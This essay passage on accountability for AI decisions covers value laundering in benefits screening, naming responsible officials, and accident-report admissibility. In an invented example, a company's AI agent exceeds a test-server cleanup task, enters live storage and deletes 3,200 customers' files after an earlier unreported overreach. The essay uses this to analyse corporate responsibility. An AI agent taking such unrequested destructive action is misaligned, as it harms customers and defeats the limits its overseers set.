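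The person a company or agency names as accountable should be someone who took part in the decisions that matter, and the people affected need a right to question that person. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives the example of a public employee who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuitable for the post. She hasn't been properly trained and is short of time. She can honestly explain why she used the software, but she doesn't know what was wrong with it, so her explanation is no use to a rejected applicant. Her boss could explain the poor training and the deadlines, but the applicant has no right to question her boss.

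### Choices that look like calculations

Caputo uses the term *value laundering* for hiding a political or moral choice inside an AI system so that it looks technical. He would require agencies to state such choices in the official record, including how they decided what weight to give each factor, what error rates to tolerate and which trade-offs to make.

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to screen 10,000 disability claims, of which 1,000 are ineligible (the numbers are invented). On a strict setting, the program rejects 900 of the ineligible claims but also 450 eligible ones. On a lenient setting, it rejects 700 ineligible claims and 90 eligible ones. The strict setting stops 200 more improper payments and turns away 360 more people who qualify. Whoever chooses it has decided that preventing one improper payment justifies 1.8 wrongful refusals. That decision may be defensible, but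 data cannot show that it is correct.

Under Caputo's proposal, the official would have to explain that choice, and Houston's school district would have had to say how many good teachers it was willing to lose to dismiss a bad one. Caputo also wants agencies to give notice when an update significantly changes a system's results. Otherwise a supplier could move the program from the lenient setting to the strict one, and the rule would change without any official deciding that it should.

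The proposal is not law, and it covers government agencies rather than private companies. Officials could also invent respectable reasons after the fact, and Caputo admits that the dossier will be just more paperwork if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. But claimants would learn even from an invented reason that there was a choice to dispute, which laundering the decision hides from them.

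### "Our agent went rogue"

Fernhill, an invented company, stores drawings for small firms of architects. It announces: "Our agent went rogue and deleted customer files." If it had kept good records, it could have written this instead:

> On 4 May one of our engineers asked an AI agent to delete old files from a test server. The agent also logged into our live storage, which was not part of the task, and deleted 3,200 files belonging to 41 customers. It could do this because its account had permission to delete live files without anyone's approval. Ruth Adeyemi, our operations director, gave it that permission in March to save about six hours of staff time a week. In April the agent entered live storage during another task, and we left the permission in place. We do not yet know why the agent goes beyond its tasks. We have saved its logs and asked the developer to rerun the job. Ms Adeyemi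 has suspended the agent. She will answer customers' questions on 12 May and explain the decisions we made in March and April. We will pay to restore the files whatever the developer finds.

The new statement still makes clear that the agent did something nobody had asked it to do. A customer who reads it also knows to ask about the permission and the April warning, which she could not have guessed from the word "rogue". Fernhill made a value choice when it decided that saving the six hours of staff time was worth the risk of letting software delete customers' drawings unchecked, and customers may disagree.

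Fernhill might have made the opposite mistake and announced only that an employee had set the permissions incorrectly. Adding the agent's behaviour would correct that announcement and produce the same statement.

A lawyer would probably advise Fernhill to leave out the sentence about April, because it helps anyone who wants to sue. Many companies won't accept that risk unless a law or a contract requires them to. The lawyer might also suggest waiting until the investigation is over. That advice is weaker, since Fernhill already knows from its own records who gave the agent access. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident, although the final report may take a year. Fernhill can likewise explain the permission in May even if the developer needs until autumn to explain the agent's behavior.

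### What could go wrong

Naming many contributors can dilute the blame. Fernhill's customers read about an agent, a developer, an engineer and a director, and may conclude that everyone was slightly at fault and nobody seriously so. To prevent this, one person should be responsible for giving customers the full account, which should name each of the others only with a specific decision or action. The shares of blame need not add up to 100 per cent, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same loss. Fernhill should also compensate its customers in full and settle the developer's share of the bill later. If the individuals' faults still seem too small for the harm, the company itself can bear responsibility. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defends civil and even criminal liability for companies on this basis.

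If investigators report that the agent tends to exceed its tasks, Fernhill's lawyers might also quote that finding in court as a defence. The U.S. Code prevents this for air accidents by barring the use of any part of an accident board report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the judge also removed the parts of an expert's statement that relied on such a report.

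HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014) explains that English courts, by contrast, admit British air accident reports in civil cases. The defendant in *Rogers v Hoyle* had challenged such a report, but Mr Justice Leggatt ruled it admissible (2013) and the Court of Appeal upheld his ruling. Keeping reports out of court can therefore deprive victims of good evidence as well as companies of an excuse. Courts should be able to see the company's logs and test results whether or not the law admits investigators' conclusions.

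If the investigators find that the agent tends to exceed its tasks, they should also report what the developer and Fernhill knew about this tendency, and when. Fernhill's lawyers would then find it hard to cite the tendency without drawing attention to the April warning. This would also partly address the worry in the Princeton report on the Hugging Face break-in that questions about a model distract people from what the company's staff did.

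Finally, the named person may be a scapegoat. Schmitz and Bryson, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, require an accountable person to have both real discretion and something to lose. A person who has something to lose but no real discretion is a moral crumple zone. So Fernhill has to choose its named person before anything goes wrong and give her the information, time and power that Medsker and Virmani require for real oversight.

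Records can show whether she had them. Caputo suggests checking how often officials reject an AI system's recommendations, and whether they approve them faster than anyone could read them. An official who never rejects one may be careless, or may have no time to do more than approve them. At Fernhill, if a message from April shows that Ms Adeyemi asked to withdraw the agent's permission and that the chief executive refused because of the six hours a week, he should be the one to face the customers on 12 May.
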